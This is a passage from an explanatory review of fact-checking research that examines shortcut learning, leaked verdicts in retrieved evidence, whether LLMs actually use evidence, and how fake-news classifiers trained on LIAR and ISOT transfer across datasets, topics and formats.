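Some of these pairs are near-copies, like the two claims about Boeing's factory. In others, the training claim is no help. For example, the nearest match to a claim that 90 percent of people in Arkansas still love Bill Clinton is one about how many Americans believe that Barack Obama is a Muslim. RoBERTa must have labelled the Clinton claim correctly for some other reason, possibly luck.

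### How far can we trust GPT-4 as the comparison?

GPT-4's scores depend on the model version and the prompt. With the true-or-false prompt, the March 2023 version labelled 66.5 percent of LIAR's test claims correctly. The June 2023 version labelled 56.0 percent correctly, about the same as always answering "true". The LIAR-New results come from the March version. The reversal between GPT-4 and RoBERTa might have looked different a few months later, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models available in 2026.

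GPT-4 also needed permission to be unsure. With the two prompts in the comparison, it refused fewer than ten of LIAR-New's claims, so it was guessing on hundreds of claims that lacked context. When another prompt allowed it to answer 0.5 if it was uncertain, it did so for 906 claims:

| Group | Answered "uncertain" | Share of the group | Macro F1 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 248 | 27% | 75.1 |
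| Hard | 352 | 61% | 78.4 |
| Impossible | 306 | 68% | 70.4 |

GPT-4 could identify missing context fairly well, though it still gave a definite answer to about 140 Impossible claims. With the same prompt, it set aside 914 of the 1,267 LIAR test claims as uncertain and labelled 82.2 percent of the rest correctly. Many of the 914 may be uncheckable, but GPT-4 also labelled more than a quarter of the Possible claims in LIAR-New as uncertain, so that label does not prove that a claim lacks context.

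### An audit of 29 datasets

Thibault and colleagues extended the question to 29 datasets of claims. Eight annotators judged 1,230 claims, about 42 from each dataset, and sorted them into three categories. A claim was feasible if its text gave an AI system enough context to determine whether it was true. It was feasible with web search if key information was missing but available online, such as the exact law behind a claim about Spain's lockdown rules. It was not feasible if its meaning would remain unclear even after a search, as with a statement that COVID-19 cases were rising because of more testing, with no place or date.

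All eight annotators found that at least half of the claims they saw could not feasibly be assessed without a search. An AI annotator, which judged 300 claims per dataset, agreed. Models that see only the claim therefore often have to label claims that nobody could assess from the text and prior knowledge alone.

The researchers then counted a dataset as suitable for a system that can search if at least 75 percent of its claims were feasible. Only five of the 29 datasets passed: FEVER, FEVEROUS, HoVer, FaVIQ and Climate-Fever. The first three are based on Wikipedia, and FaVIQ is based on questions that people typed into Google. Their claims probably name the people and places involved because somebody wrote them to be checked. LIAR and LIAR-New both failed. Their claims come from politicians and social media users, who can rely on their audience to know the context.

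The result for any single dataset is rough. With 42 claims, an estimate of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points, and pairs of annotators agreed on only 77 percent of the claims they both judged. Disagreements were also hard to resolve, because an annotator who notices a second reading can be right even if everyone else missed it. Thibault and colleagues therefore averaged a lenient count and a strict one, in which one "not feasible" was enough to settle a disagreement between two annotators.

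By LIAR-New's own Possibility labels, 77 percent of its claims are Possible or Hard, so it would narrowly pass the audit. The LIAR-New study and the audit share several researchers, so the audit isn't an independent replication. The audit's overall finding is more secure than its result for LIAR-New, because the overall finding rests on all 1,230 claims and many datasets had a large share of infeasible claims even under the lenient count.

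### Why such data reward the best guesser

An infeasible claim still has a label, and a model is still scored as correct for matching it. During training, the model cannot reduce its loss on such a claim by learning to check it, because the text lacks the necessary information. It can only memorise the claim or learn a cue that correlates with the label. If half of the training claims are infeasible, half of the training signal favours learning cues.

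Training on claims that are impossible to check may also harm models that know more to begin with. In the paper that introduced LIAR-New, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on LIAR lowered its accuracy on the test set from 67.3 to 57.2 percent. The paper suggests that the impossible claims may have been especially damaging, but it does not test this by leaving them out. The drop could also have come from converting the six ratings into scores between 0 and 100.

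Including infeasible claims in a test set can change which model scores higher. On LIAR-New as a whole, RoBERTa trained on six ratings scores 64.0 percent and GPT-4 with the score prompt scores 60.5 percent. On the Possible claims alone, RoBERTa falls to 57.3 percent, while GPT-4 scores 61.5 percent. A researcher who saw only the overall result would choose the model that is worse at labelling checkable claims. Thibault and colleagues warn that such comparisons may identify "the best shortcut learner" instead of the model that generalises best.

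Reporting scores separately for feasible claims would avoid the problem on LIAR-New, which already has feasibility labels. For LIAR, someone would first have to label the test set. Thibault and colleagues recommend an easier precaution for any dataset: reading at least 25 claims that the model got right and 25 that it got wrong. GPT-4 refused to score 69 of LIAR's test entries, about one in twenty, so a sample of 50 would probably include two or three of them.

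## Do models that are given evidence use it?

Since a claim-only model often lacks the facts it needs, researchers build classifiers that also take evidence as input, usually the results of a web search for the claim. These models tend to score higher, but this does not show that they compare the claim with the evidence. In the best-known test, BERT predicted PolitiFact's ratings better from the evidence alone than from the evidence and claim together. Much of that evidence repeated fact-checkers' verdicts.

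### The logic of leaving out the claim

Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, reasoned that a model that judges a claim by comparing it with evidence needs both texts. The claim alone may not contain enough information, and the evidence alone leaves the claim unknown. A model given both should therefore outperform a model given only one. If an evidence-only model does just as well, its score must come from some regularity in the evidence.

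Their example is a pair of claims, "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". A search might return the same pages for both. An evidence-only model would then give both claims the same label and be wrong about one of them. It can't score above 50 percent on such pairs, however good the evidence is.

Failing this test can suggest that a model does not compare the claim with the evidence, but passing it does not prove that the model does. A model could beat both single-input models by combining a politician's name in the claim with a debunking tone in the evidence. An "evidence-only" model may also in effect see the claim, because search engines look for pages that contain the words of the query, so the results often repeat it.

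### Results on PolitiFact and Snopes claims

The data came from MultiFC, which Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues (2019) collected from 26 English-language fact-checking websites, though Murayama and colleagues counted 38. Augenstein and colleagues reported significant gains from adding evidence, with a best macro F1 of 49.2 percent.

Hansen and colleagues used 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, a site that mostly checks rumours. The evidence for each claim was the short text, or snippet, that Google showed for each of its top ten results. They removed results from the website that had checked the claim. They then trained three types of model on the claim, the evidence or both:

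- a random forest that counts words;
- an LSTM that reads GloVe word vectors and learns how much weight to give each snippet;
- BERT, which in the joint version encodes the claim alone and again with each snippet, then combines the results.

These are the macro F1 scores, with six labels for PolitiFact and five for Snopes:

| Model | Input | PolitiFact | Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Claim | 0.255 | 0.231 |
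| | Evidence | 0.299 | 0.280 |
| | Both | 0.304 | 0.271 |
| LSTM | Claim | 0.237 | 0.243 |
| | Evidence | 0.295 | 0.253 |
| | Both | 0.294 | 0.253 |
| BERT | Claim | 0.282 | 0.312 |
| | Evidence | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| | Both | 0.292 | 0.313 |

On PolitiFact, every type of model scored higher when given only the evidence than when given only the claim. Adding the claim to the evidence made almost no difference to the random forest or the LSTM, but BERT's micro F1 fell from 0.351 to 0.285. Micro F1 normally equals accuracy in a task like this, so the drop means about 180 fewer correct answers on some 2,700 test claims, too many to attribute to sampling error.

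The Snopes results are less clear. BERT had a slightly higher macro F1 with evidence alone than with both claim and evidence, but a few answers could reverse that difference, because only about 28 test claims are labeled "mostly true" and they determine a fifth of the score. In micro F1, all three types of model did better with both inputs than with evidence alone (0.556 against 0.531 for BERT), as expected if they compare the claim with the evidence. But 64 percent of Snopes claims are false, so a program that always answered "false" would be more accurate than any of these models.

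Hansen and colleagues also tested each model on claims from the website it wasn't trained on, after merging Pants on Fire with false. Models trained on Snopes scored between 0.19 and 0.23 on PolitiFact, where guessing in proportion to the labels would score about 0.20. BERT trained on PolitiFact did best on Snopes when it was given only the evidence, scoring 0.286 compared with 0.259 when it was given both the claim and the evidence. Using both inputs gave the lowest score in five of the six combinations of model type and direction. If the models given both had learned a general way to compare a claim with evidence, it should have helped them on the other website.

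### Why did adding the claim hurt BERT?

A well-trained model could have ignored the added claim and still scored 0.359, so the drop to 0.292 suggests that something went wrong in training.

A second experiment supports this. Hansen and colleagues removed the snippets one by one, starting from either the top or the bottom of Google's ranking. The joint random forest and LSTM quickly got worse, but the joint BERT model hardly changed. It must have relied mainly on the claim, which would also explain why its score was so close to claim-only BERT's. Hansen and colleagues conclude that models exploit a signal in the evidence and can ignore the claim. That fits the random forest and the LSTM, but the joint BERT model seems to have ignored the evidence.

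A simpler design avoided the drop. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, used the same data but gave BERT the claim and all the snippets as one continuous text. They also included the titles of the web pages, which raised the PolitiFact scores considerably. On PolitiFact, macro F1 was 52.0 percent with the evidence alone and 52.6 percent with the claim added. On Snopes, it was 30.5 and 32.7 percent. Poor training is therefore a good explanation for why adding the claim lowered scores in the original experiment, but it does not explain why BERT did nearly as well without the claim even in the better design.

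Something in the evidence must predict the rating. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a claim's truth affects what the search engine finds. For example, a search for a false rumour might bring up the blogs that spread it, and a search for a correct statistic might bring up a government report. More directly, some of the pages may repeat the verdict. Removing PolitiFact's own pages does not remove a Snopes article on the same rumour or a newspaper's report on what PolitiFact found.

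### Is it the emotional tone of the evidence?

In *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), a different paper with the same main title, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues suspected that BERT was responding to tone. They expected the model to need the claim again if they removed emotional and stylistic signals from the texts. In one version they kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives. In another they removed stop words such as "we" and "will", and in a third a language model rewrote the texts in a less formal style. They also built a model that instead added scores for the intensity of eight emotions, such as anger and trust. The table shows macro F1, with the evidence-only scores calculated from the differences they report.

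| Version | Snopes, evidence | Snopes, both | PolitiFact, evidence | PolitiFact, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 0.298 | 0.295 | 0.320 | 0.282 |
| Only nouns, verbs and adjectives | 0.294 | 0.340 | 0.307 | 0.285 |
| No stop words | 0.261 | 0.304 | 0.326 | 0.303 |
| Less formal style | 0.304 | 0.332 | not reported | not reported |
| Added emotion scores | 0.306 | 0.344 | 0.333 | 0.318 |

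On Snopes, the claim became useful in all four altered versions, but on PolitiFact, evidence alone still performed best in every version. Kelk and colleagues conclude that style and tone have become "a crutch for fact-checking models".

The scores only weakly support the idea that the evidence-only model relied on style. If it had, its score should have fallen when the style was removed. Keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives lowered it by just 0.004, and the claim became useful because the model given both claim and evidence improved. Removing stop words did lower the evidence-only score, by 0.037, but these are the best results from many combinations. Kelk and colleagues also describe merging the ratings into three labels, for which guessing in proportion to label frequency would score 0.33. If the reported scores refer to those three labels, hardly any of them beats guessing.

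If the evidence repeats the verdict, that would explain why none of the changes helped on PolitiFact. "False" is an adjective, so the word filter and stop-word removal both leave it in.

### Why evidence against a false claim is often missing

A fact-checking system usually searches for text that contradicts the claim. Glockner and colleagues call such text global counter-evidence. If it is correct, the claim cannot be true. Official income statistics, for example, can refute a claim that the poorest Americans gained the most in the 1980s.

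Many false claims have no such counter-evidence. One example is a claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. No health agency would have stated beforehand that vaccine production spares sharks, because nobody had reason to say so until the rumour appeared. PolitiFact refuted the claim by showing that it rested on a false assumption, that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

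This strategy requires what Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's actual reason for the claim. A document about squalene does not contradict a claim about killing sharks unless the reader knows that the claim depends on it. A system that has only the claim's text cannot establish that connection.

To find out how common the problem is, they read the fact-checks of 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes. They set aside 25 that were unsuitable for a text-based system, such as claims about manipulated images, and identified the main strategy for the other 75:

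| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Source guarantee needed |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's source or reasoning does not support it | 35 | yes |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | yes |
| Found global counter-evidence | 20 | no |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 | no |
| Relied entirely on experts | 1 | no |

Only 27 percent of the refutations used the kind of evidence that these systems look for. Two of the researchers agreed on nine of ten claims in a pilot, but the exact share is uncertain because the sample is small and fact-checkers often combine strategies. The sample also contains no true claims, for which supporting evidence may be easier to find.

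### How much of the evidence contains the verdict?

Once fact-checkers publish an article, the missing counter-evidence exists, and a search engine will find it. Glockner and colleagues call evidence leaked if it contains information that became available only after the claim was verified. They require realistic evidence to be unleaked and also sufficient to justify the verdict. None of the ten datasets of real-world misinformation they surveyed met both requirements. (LIAR-PLUS fails because its justifications come from the fact-checks themselves.)

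Researchers checked the evidence attached to 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC for the web addresses of 19 fact-checking outlets and for expressions such as "hoax", "fake" and "fact check". At least one of these appeared in the evidence for 11,267 claims, or 69.7 percent. Deleting every fact-checker's website would not have removed all of this evidence, which included a Pinterest post that attributed a story about the singer Merle Haggard's will to "fake news reports".

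The search flagged some claims wrongly and missed leaks for others. Glockner and colleagues read the flagged snippets for 100 claims and confirmed a leak for 97. They also read the evidence for 100 unflagged claims and found leaks for 32. These figures suggest that about 77 percent of the false claims have leaked evidence (0.697 × 0.97 + 0.303 × 0.32). Only 15 of the 100 unflagged claims had unleaked evidence against them.

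Their most informative experiment used 2,103 PolitiFact test claims that had both leaked and unleaked snippets. They gave the same trained evidence-only BERT model first one kind and then the other, and compared it with a claim-only model:

| Input | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked snippets | 57.6% | 58.5% |
| Unleaked snippets | 25.8% | 25.9% |
| Claim only | 28.8% | 29.5% |

The claims and labels were identical, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap. Without leaks, the evidence was less useful to BERT than the claim alone. At least on PolitiFact, there is therefore little need for the theory that search results differ with the truth of the query. This model was trained on evidence that included verdicts, so unleaked evidence might have been more useful to a model trained only on unleaked evidence. But the leaks clearly account for most of this model's score.

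On Snopes, the same comparison gave almost equal macro F1 scores, 25.8 percent with leaked snippets and 26.0 without, but the leaks changed the model's answers. With leaked snippets, it correctly classified 93.5 percent of the false claims and only 14.0 percent of the true ones, compared with 73.9 and 33.3 percent without them. The model apparently treated any sign of a fact-check as a sign that the claim was false, which is a shortcut because fact-checkers also confirm claims.

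Researchers have tried to filter out leaks. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) introduced a dataset of 91,632 articles for training a detector of leaked and unreliable evidence, and found worrying amounts of both in some widely used datasets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses the fact-checker's article as evidence after GPT-4o-mini deletes every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict. This filtering is more thorough than the list of forbidden words used for LIAR-PLUS, but the remaining text would still count as leaked under Glockner and colleagues' definition.

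### What happens when the evidence changes?

A more direct test of whether a model uses evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. In *X-FACT*, Gupta and Srikumar (2021) tried a crude version of this test with claims in 25 languages. A multilingual BERT model reached a macro F1 of 38.2 percent from the claim alone and 38.9 with search snippets. When they trained it with random snippets in the same language, it still reached 37.5. The real snippets added almost nothing, perhaps because they were often uninformative. Of 100 Hindi examples they read, only 45 had snippets with enough information to judge the claim.

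Better tests use evidence that settles the question. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced such a test, VitaminC, built from revisions to Wikipedia. Each claim comes with two nearly identical sentences, only one of which supports it. For a claim that Toyota had sold more than 5 million Prius cars, for example, one sentence gives sales of 4.7 million and the other 5.264 million. A model that ignores the evidence must give the same answer both times. FEVER is a dataset of claims that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia, and models that see only the claim do surprisingly well on it. A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56 percent of the VitaminC cases.

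In a similar test on FEVER, *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) kept the claim and swapped the evidence. The model's answer matched the new evidence about 46 percent of the time and the original label about 23 percent. The swap affected the model's answers, but more than half of them were wrong given the new evidence.

#### Changing a number

Large language models do better on some of these tests. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, gave Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, 5,227 pairs of examples from VitaminC that differed only in a number in the evidence. Without fine-tuning, it judged both examples correctly in 84 percent of the pairs.

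They also altered true claims and left the evidence alone. One altered claim put the American unemployment rate in February 2020 at "six percent", while the evidence gave the correct figure of 3.5 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 74.0 percent of the altered claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 73.9 percent. These averages are somewhat unfair because they include claims in which "#" symbols replaced the number. The test counted "false" as the correct answer for those, though "unverifiable" would be a more natural answer. Without these claims, GPT-5.4 Pro's average would be about 87 percent.

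After ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered claims, Qwen3-8B recognised 95.8 percent of the original true claims, up from 86.4 percent, but rejected only 8.7 percent of the altered ones, down from 62.8 percent. A test set without altered claims would have shown only the improvement. Aarnes and Setty conclude that the model had learned to confirm the wording of a claim without checking it against the evidence.

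#### Taking the evidence away

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models to label a claim and cite the sentences that justified the label. They then deleted the cited sentences, asked again, and repeated this for four rounds. A model that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once that evidence is gone.

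On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini kept 45 percent of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22 percent after the fourth. Llama-3.1-8B kept 56 percent and 32 percent. Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to facts stored in the models. They acknowledge that FEVER's documents often contain other sentences that support the same answer, which explains part of it. That explanation becomes less convincing with each round of deletions.

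Fine-tuning again improved accuracy but made the model rely less on the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 83 to 96 percent, and it kept 89 percent of that accuracy after the first deletion. However, its training data contained no claims labeled "not enough information", so it may have kept its answers only because it had no examples of abstaining to learn from.

#### Reversing the evidence

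*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to political fact-checking, with claims from PolitiFact, Snopes and a dataset of numerical claims. The researchers first asked seven language models for verdicts without evidence, several times per claim. When a model was right, they showed it false evidence that GPT-4o had written by reversing the real evidence. When it was wrong, they showed it the real evidence. The table covers claims on which a model gave the same verdict every time in those first answers, and omits Mistral-7B, which was rarely that consistent.

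| Model | Correct verdicts changed by false evidence | Wrong verdicts changed by real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 28% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 51% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 70% | 31% |

All six models responded to evidence, so they were not simply repeating what they had memorised. But none followed it consistently, and only DeepSeek-v3 was clearly more responsive to real evidence than to false evidence. Sun and colleagues count resistance to false evidence as a success, but it would fail the standard of Schuster and colleagues, who want the verdict to follow from the evidence provided. A fact-checking tool needs to use the evidence it retrieves but also to reject some of it, since search results can be false.

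The models were more easily swayed by false evidence than by real evidence, perhaps partly because GPT-4o wrote the false evidence specifically to point to the opposite verdict, whereas real evidence about political claims is often indirect, as Glockner and colleagues found. Llama3-8B corrected only 31 percent of its wrong verdicts here, but 95 percent when the claims were about news events after its training. But every claim in that news test was true, so a model could do well by accepting any claim that the evidence mentioned.

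Evidence retrieved by search can also be too poor to help. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that replacing retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On a dataset of climate claims, claim-only models outperformed language models given search results. A model that ignores such results may score higher than one that uses them, so its accuracy would not show that it had ignored the evidence.

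## Do the learned rules survive a change of dataset, topic or period?

A shortcut fails on data that lack the regularity it relies on. Researchers can therefore test for shortcuts by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another, or by splitting a dataset by topic or date instead of at random. RoBERTa trained on LIAR does as well on PolitiFact claims from several years later as it does on LIAR, but it does poorly on news articles. Classifiers trained on a popular collection of news articles do only slightly better than chance on LIAR.

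### From LIAR to later claims and to articles

The mildest change is to later claims rated by the same fact-checker. RoBERTa-large, trained on LIAR's six ratings, has an F1 of 64.1 percent on LIAR's test set when its predictions are merged into true and false. On LIAR-New, which contains claims from 2021 and 2022, its macro F1 is 64.0 percent.

The LIAR-New result is the better of the two after allowing for class imbalance, since only about 15 percent of its claims are true and such an imbalance usually lowers macro F1. The published scores imply that RoBERTa correctly classified about 62 percent of LIAR-New's true claims and 78 percent of its false ones, an average of 70 percent, compared with about 64 percent on LIAR. LIAR-New may be easier because most of its false claims have one of the two lowest ratings and fewer fall near the boundary between half-true and mostly false.

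Still, what RoBERTa had learned from LIAR worked on later claims. RoBERTa also did best on the claims that annotators considered impossible to check, so it had probably learned a pattern in which claims PolitiFact selects rather than factual knowledge. Such a pattern could work on PolitiFact's claims for years but fail on claims from other sources.

*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* also tested RoBERTa on CT-FAN-22, a collection of articles with verdicts from 20 fact-checking websites. The researchers grouped LIAR's six ratings into three pairs to match the labels false, partially false and true. They left out a fourth label, "other", and gave the models the text of each article without its title. These are the results for the English articles:

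| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, not trained on either dataset | 71.4% | 58.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on LIAR | 50.0% | 36.5% |

Guessing in proportion to the label frequencies would give a macro F1 of 33 percent, so little of what RoBERTa had learned was useful here. Always answering "false" might even have been more accurate than RoBERTa. It would be correct about 54 percent of the time if the English test set has 315 false articles, as the paper reports. The paper's label counts for that set do not add up, apparently because the other three come from the German test set.

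A model that had learned to check short claims properly might also struggle on this test, because CT-FAN-22 has whole articles instead of short statements, and another website's "partially false" may not match PolitiFact's middle ratings. The dataset is hard even for models trained on it. With the "other" category included, the best earlier system reached 54.7 percent accuracy, compared with 47.5 percent for RoBERTa, which could not answer "other". GPT-4 did much better on the same articles, though some of the fact-checks may have been in its pretraining data.

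*Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) reports a milder loss for large language models. Its method finds a "falsehood direction" in a model's internal vectors, along which false claims differ from true ones, instead of training a classifier on the text. When a direction from LIAR was applied to FACTORS, another dataset of statements without evidence, or the reverse, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percent relative to the original dataset. A direction from AVERITEC, whose claims depend more on evidence, lost up to 20 percent on FACTORS. These losses may be larger than they sound, because if accuracy on the original dataset were 62 percent, a relative drop of 10 percent would remove about half of the margin over a coin toss.

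### An audit of a corpus with near-perfect scores

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined transfer in the opposite direction, from articles to LIAR. The training data came from ISOT, a widely used corpus of 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 98 percent on ISOT.

Verma first looked for obvious giveaways, using a logistic regression that counts words and word pairs:

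- **The subject field.** Real articles are filed under two subjects and fake ones under six others, with no overlap. A model that saw only this field, and none of the article, reached an F1 of 1.000.
- **The agency's name.** "Reuters" appears in 99.2 percent of the real articles and 0.04 percent of the fake ones.
- **Duplicates.** With an ordinary random split, 19.4 percent of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set.

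Without the subject field, the model's F1 for fake articles was 0.994. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates as well lowered it only to 0.981, so these giveaways cannot be the main reason the corpus is easy to classify. The model also needed very little data, reaching 0.933 with 543 training articles, 2 percent of the total.

Verma then deleted the words with the largest weights. F1 was 0.960 without the top 100 and still 0.926 without the top 1,000. The strongest words included "said", "video", "image", "featured" and the names of weekdays. Reuters reports attribute statements and name the day, while the flagged websites embed videos and credit their pictures. These habits affect so much of the vocabulary that deleting a list of words cannot remove them. They also have no direct connection with accuracy, since a report can follow either style whether it is true or false.

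### A new topic and far fewer fakes

To see how well these cues transfer across subjects, Verma trained models on Reuters' political news and fake articles filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news". The models were then tested on Reuters' world news and fake articles from the other three subjects, including "Middle-east". The best linear model's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807, and DistilBERT's F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.259. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

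Part of this drop comes from a change in label frequencies. Fake articles made up 46 percent of the random test set but only 12 percent of the one with new topics. Let *s* be the share of articles that are fake, *r* the share of fake articles that the model finds, and *f* the share of real articles that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

When fakes are rarer, the same false-alarm rate produces more false alarms for each fake correctly flagged. Precision and F1 therefore fall even if the model separates the two classes as well as before. To correct for this, Verma randomly removed real articles from the new test set until 46 percent of the remaining articles were fake, and averaged the results of 20 such draws. The linear model's F1 rose from 0.807 to 0.943.

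Verma concludes that changed frequencies and a poorly placed threshold account for most of the drop. But the frequencies would have done little harm alone. The table applies the formula to the linear model's error rates on familiar and new topics:

| Linear model's performance | F1 if 46% are fake | F1 if 12% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics: finds 98.8% of fakes, flags 0.6% of real articles | 0.99 | 0.97 |
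| New topics: finds 95.0% of fakes, flags 5.5% of real articles | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Either change alone lowers performance by at most five points, but both together lower it by 18. The new topics made the model wrongly flag roughly ten times as many real articles, and these errors matter much more when there are seven real articles for every fake one.

DistilBERT's errors were more extreme. It found 99.9 percent of the fakes, but its precision of 14.9 percent implies that it also flagged about 77 percent of Reuters' world news as fake. After the correction for label frequencies, its F1 was only 0.689.

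A threshold that suits one topic may be wrong for another, so Verma also measured how well the models ranked articles from most to least likely to be fake. The measure was average precision, which is the mean of the precision calculated at each fake article in the ranking. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 for the linear model and from 1.000 to 0.871 for DistilBERT. Average precision depends on the share of articles that are fake, since a random ranking scores about that share, although Verma calls the measure immune to label frequencies.

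In a separate test, Verma trained the models on earlier articles and tested them on later ones, 11 percent of which were fake. Average precision was 0.996 for the linear model and 0.9999 for DistilBERT, so the rarity of fakes explains almost none of the loss on new topics. AUC, which compares one fake article with one real article at a time, does not depend on label frequencies. On the new topics it fell to 0.987 for the linear model and 0.965 for DistilBERT, so both still ranked most articles correctly. DistilBERT's main problem was its threshold, but a developer would need labelled articles on the new topics to find a better one.

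The validation scores did not predict the poor performance on new topics, because the validation data came from the same topics as the training data. Across five training runs, DistilBERT's F1 averaged 0.9999 on the validation data and 0.26 on the new topics. Its average precision was below the linear model's in every run. The larger model had probably learned the style of the training articles more exactly, although this result comes from only one architecture with standard settings. The topics also differ in source and collection date, so topic may not be the only cause.

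### From ISOT to LIAR and to other articles

Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 LIAR statements, with the six ratings merged into two. The AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the best linear model and 0.569 for DistilBERT, where 0.5 is chance. None of the models was as accurate as always answering "real", which is right 56.4 percent of the time.

Verma writes that the models rank LIAR's statements "no better than a coin", which slightly overstates the result. With this many statements, the margin of error around an AUC of 0.5 is about three points, so something that all three models learned seems to have transferred to LIAR. It may have been another shortcut, such as politicians' names, since "Obama" and "Hillary" are among the 20 strongest words in the ISOT model.

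A more serious limitation is that the ISOT articles average about 415 words and the LIAR statements 18. A single claim rarely contains the picture credits and weekdays that the models relied on, and it lacks most of the other information in an article. The low scores could therefore be due to the change of format as much as the change of source. Verma acknowledges this and recommends a test on other articles.

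Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, ran such a test. They trained BERT on ISOT and measured macro F1 on three collections of articles:

| Test data | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Kaggle, from a public competition | 54.8% | 0.354 |
| FakeNewsNet, mostly entertainment news | 28.5% | 0.224 |

The two Kaggle scores are the same as those of a model that gives every article the same label. On FakeNewsNet, where only a quarter of the articles are fake, BERT must have labelled most of the real ones as fake. A change in text length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure on LIAR.

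Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a similar collapse in Urdu. In the training corpus, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, reached 92.9 percent accuracy on that corpus but labelled 99.7 percent of a second, balanced corpus as fake. Articles in the second corpus averaged about 165 words, so a model that had learned to label long articles as fake would label nearly all of them that way. The reported macro F1 of 0.005 must be a mistake, since giving every article the same label would score 0.33. A model trained on the second corpus, where fake and real articles had similar lengths, reached 77.3 percent accuracy on the first.

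Haroon also cut the articles in the training corpus to 50 words, and accuracy hardly changed. This does not show whether the model relied on length, because many fake articles would then have exactly 50 words while most real ones would still be shorter. A better test would have been to train on articles of equal length and see whether the model still labelled nearly everything in the second corpus as fake.

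A classifier can also transfer well because the two datasets share a shortcut, so good transfer doesn't prove that it has learned a general skill. When Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on Kaggle, it scored 0.816 on ISOT but only 0.631 on Kaggle's own test set. ISOT is easy for any model that associates the style of a news agency with real news, and a model can learn that association from another corpus.

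### Why training on such data cannot prefer truth to style

Verma explains the failures as a problem of identifiability, meaning that the training data cannot determine which of two rules is the right one. Suppose that every article has a style, which comes from its publisher, and a content, which may be true or false. If all the articles from one publisher are true and all those from the others are false, a rule about style and a rule about truth give the same answers:

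| Article | In the training data? | Answer based on style | Answer based on truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate Reuters report | yes | real | real |
| Reuters report that turned out to be false | no | real | fake |
| Accurate report on a flagged website | no | fake | real |
| False report on a flagged website | yes | fake | fake |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the rules. Without them, both rules have the same training loss, and the model will tend to learn whichever is easier. Style is visible in the text, whereas judging truth usually requires outside knowledge. Adding more articles of the same two kinds or using a larger model would not help, because the style rule would still fit every training example. The stars and moons used by Geirhos and colleagues pose the same problem, since location and shape always predict the same label in the training pictures.

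The real situation may be worse than the table shows. ISOT's fake articles come from flagged websites, which presumably also publish some accurate reports. If those reports are labelled "fake" too, a model that recognised them as accurate would have a higher loss than one that followed style, so training would favour the shortcut.

The argument is weaker for LIAR. PolitiFact has given Mitt Romney every rating on its scale, so neither his name nor his way of speaking can predict the label of every claim he makes. A model with the relevant facts would have a lower loss than one that relied on such cues. But a claim-only model may lack those facts, and LIAR contains few pairs of claims that differ only in whether they are true. Word associations can therefore remain the easiest way to reduce the loss, even though they are often wrong.

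The argument also does not prove that every model trained on ISOT must rely on style. Pretraining could make some rule about content easier to learn, and Verma does not rule out that another model or training method would find one. But researchers would need test data that include the two missing kinds of article to detect such a rule. Verma suggests collecting retracted or corrected articles from a single publisher.

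Verma recommends several easy checks for other datasets: train a model on the metadata alone, train one on 1 or 2 percent of the data, count the duplicates, and test on topics or sources that are not in the training set. For political claims, that last check could mean testing on different speakers, as Rashkin and colleagues did with their PolitiFact quotes. Training on a small sample would be less informative for LIAR, because it mainly exposes datasets on which a model quickly gets a nearly perfect score.

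### New years, events and publishers

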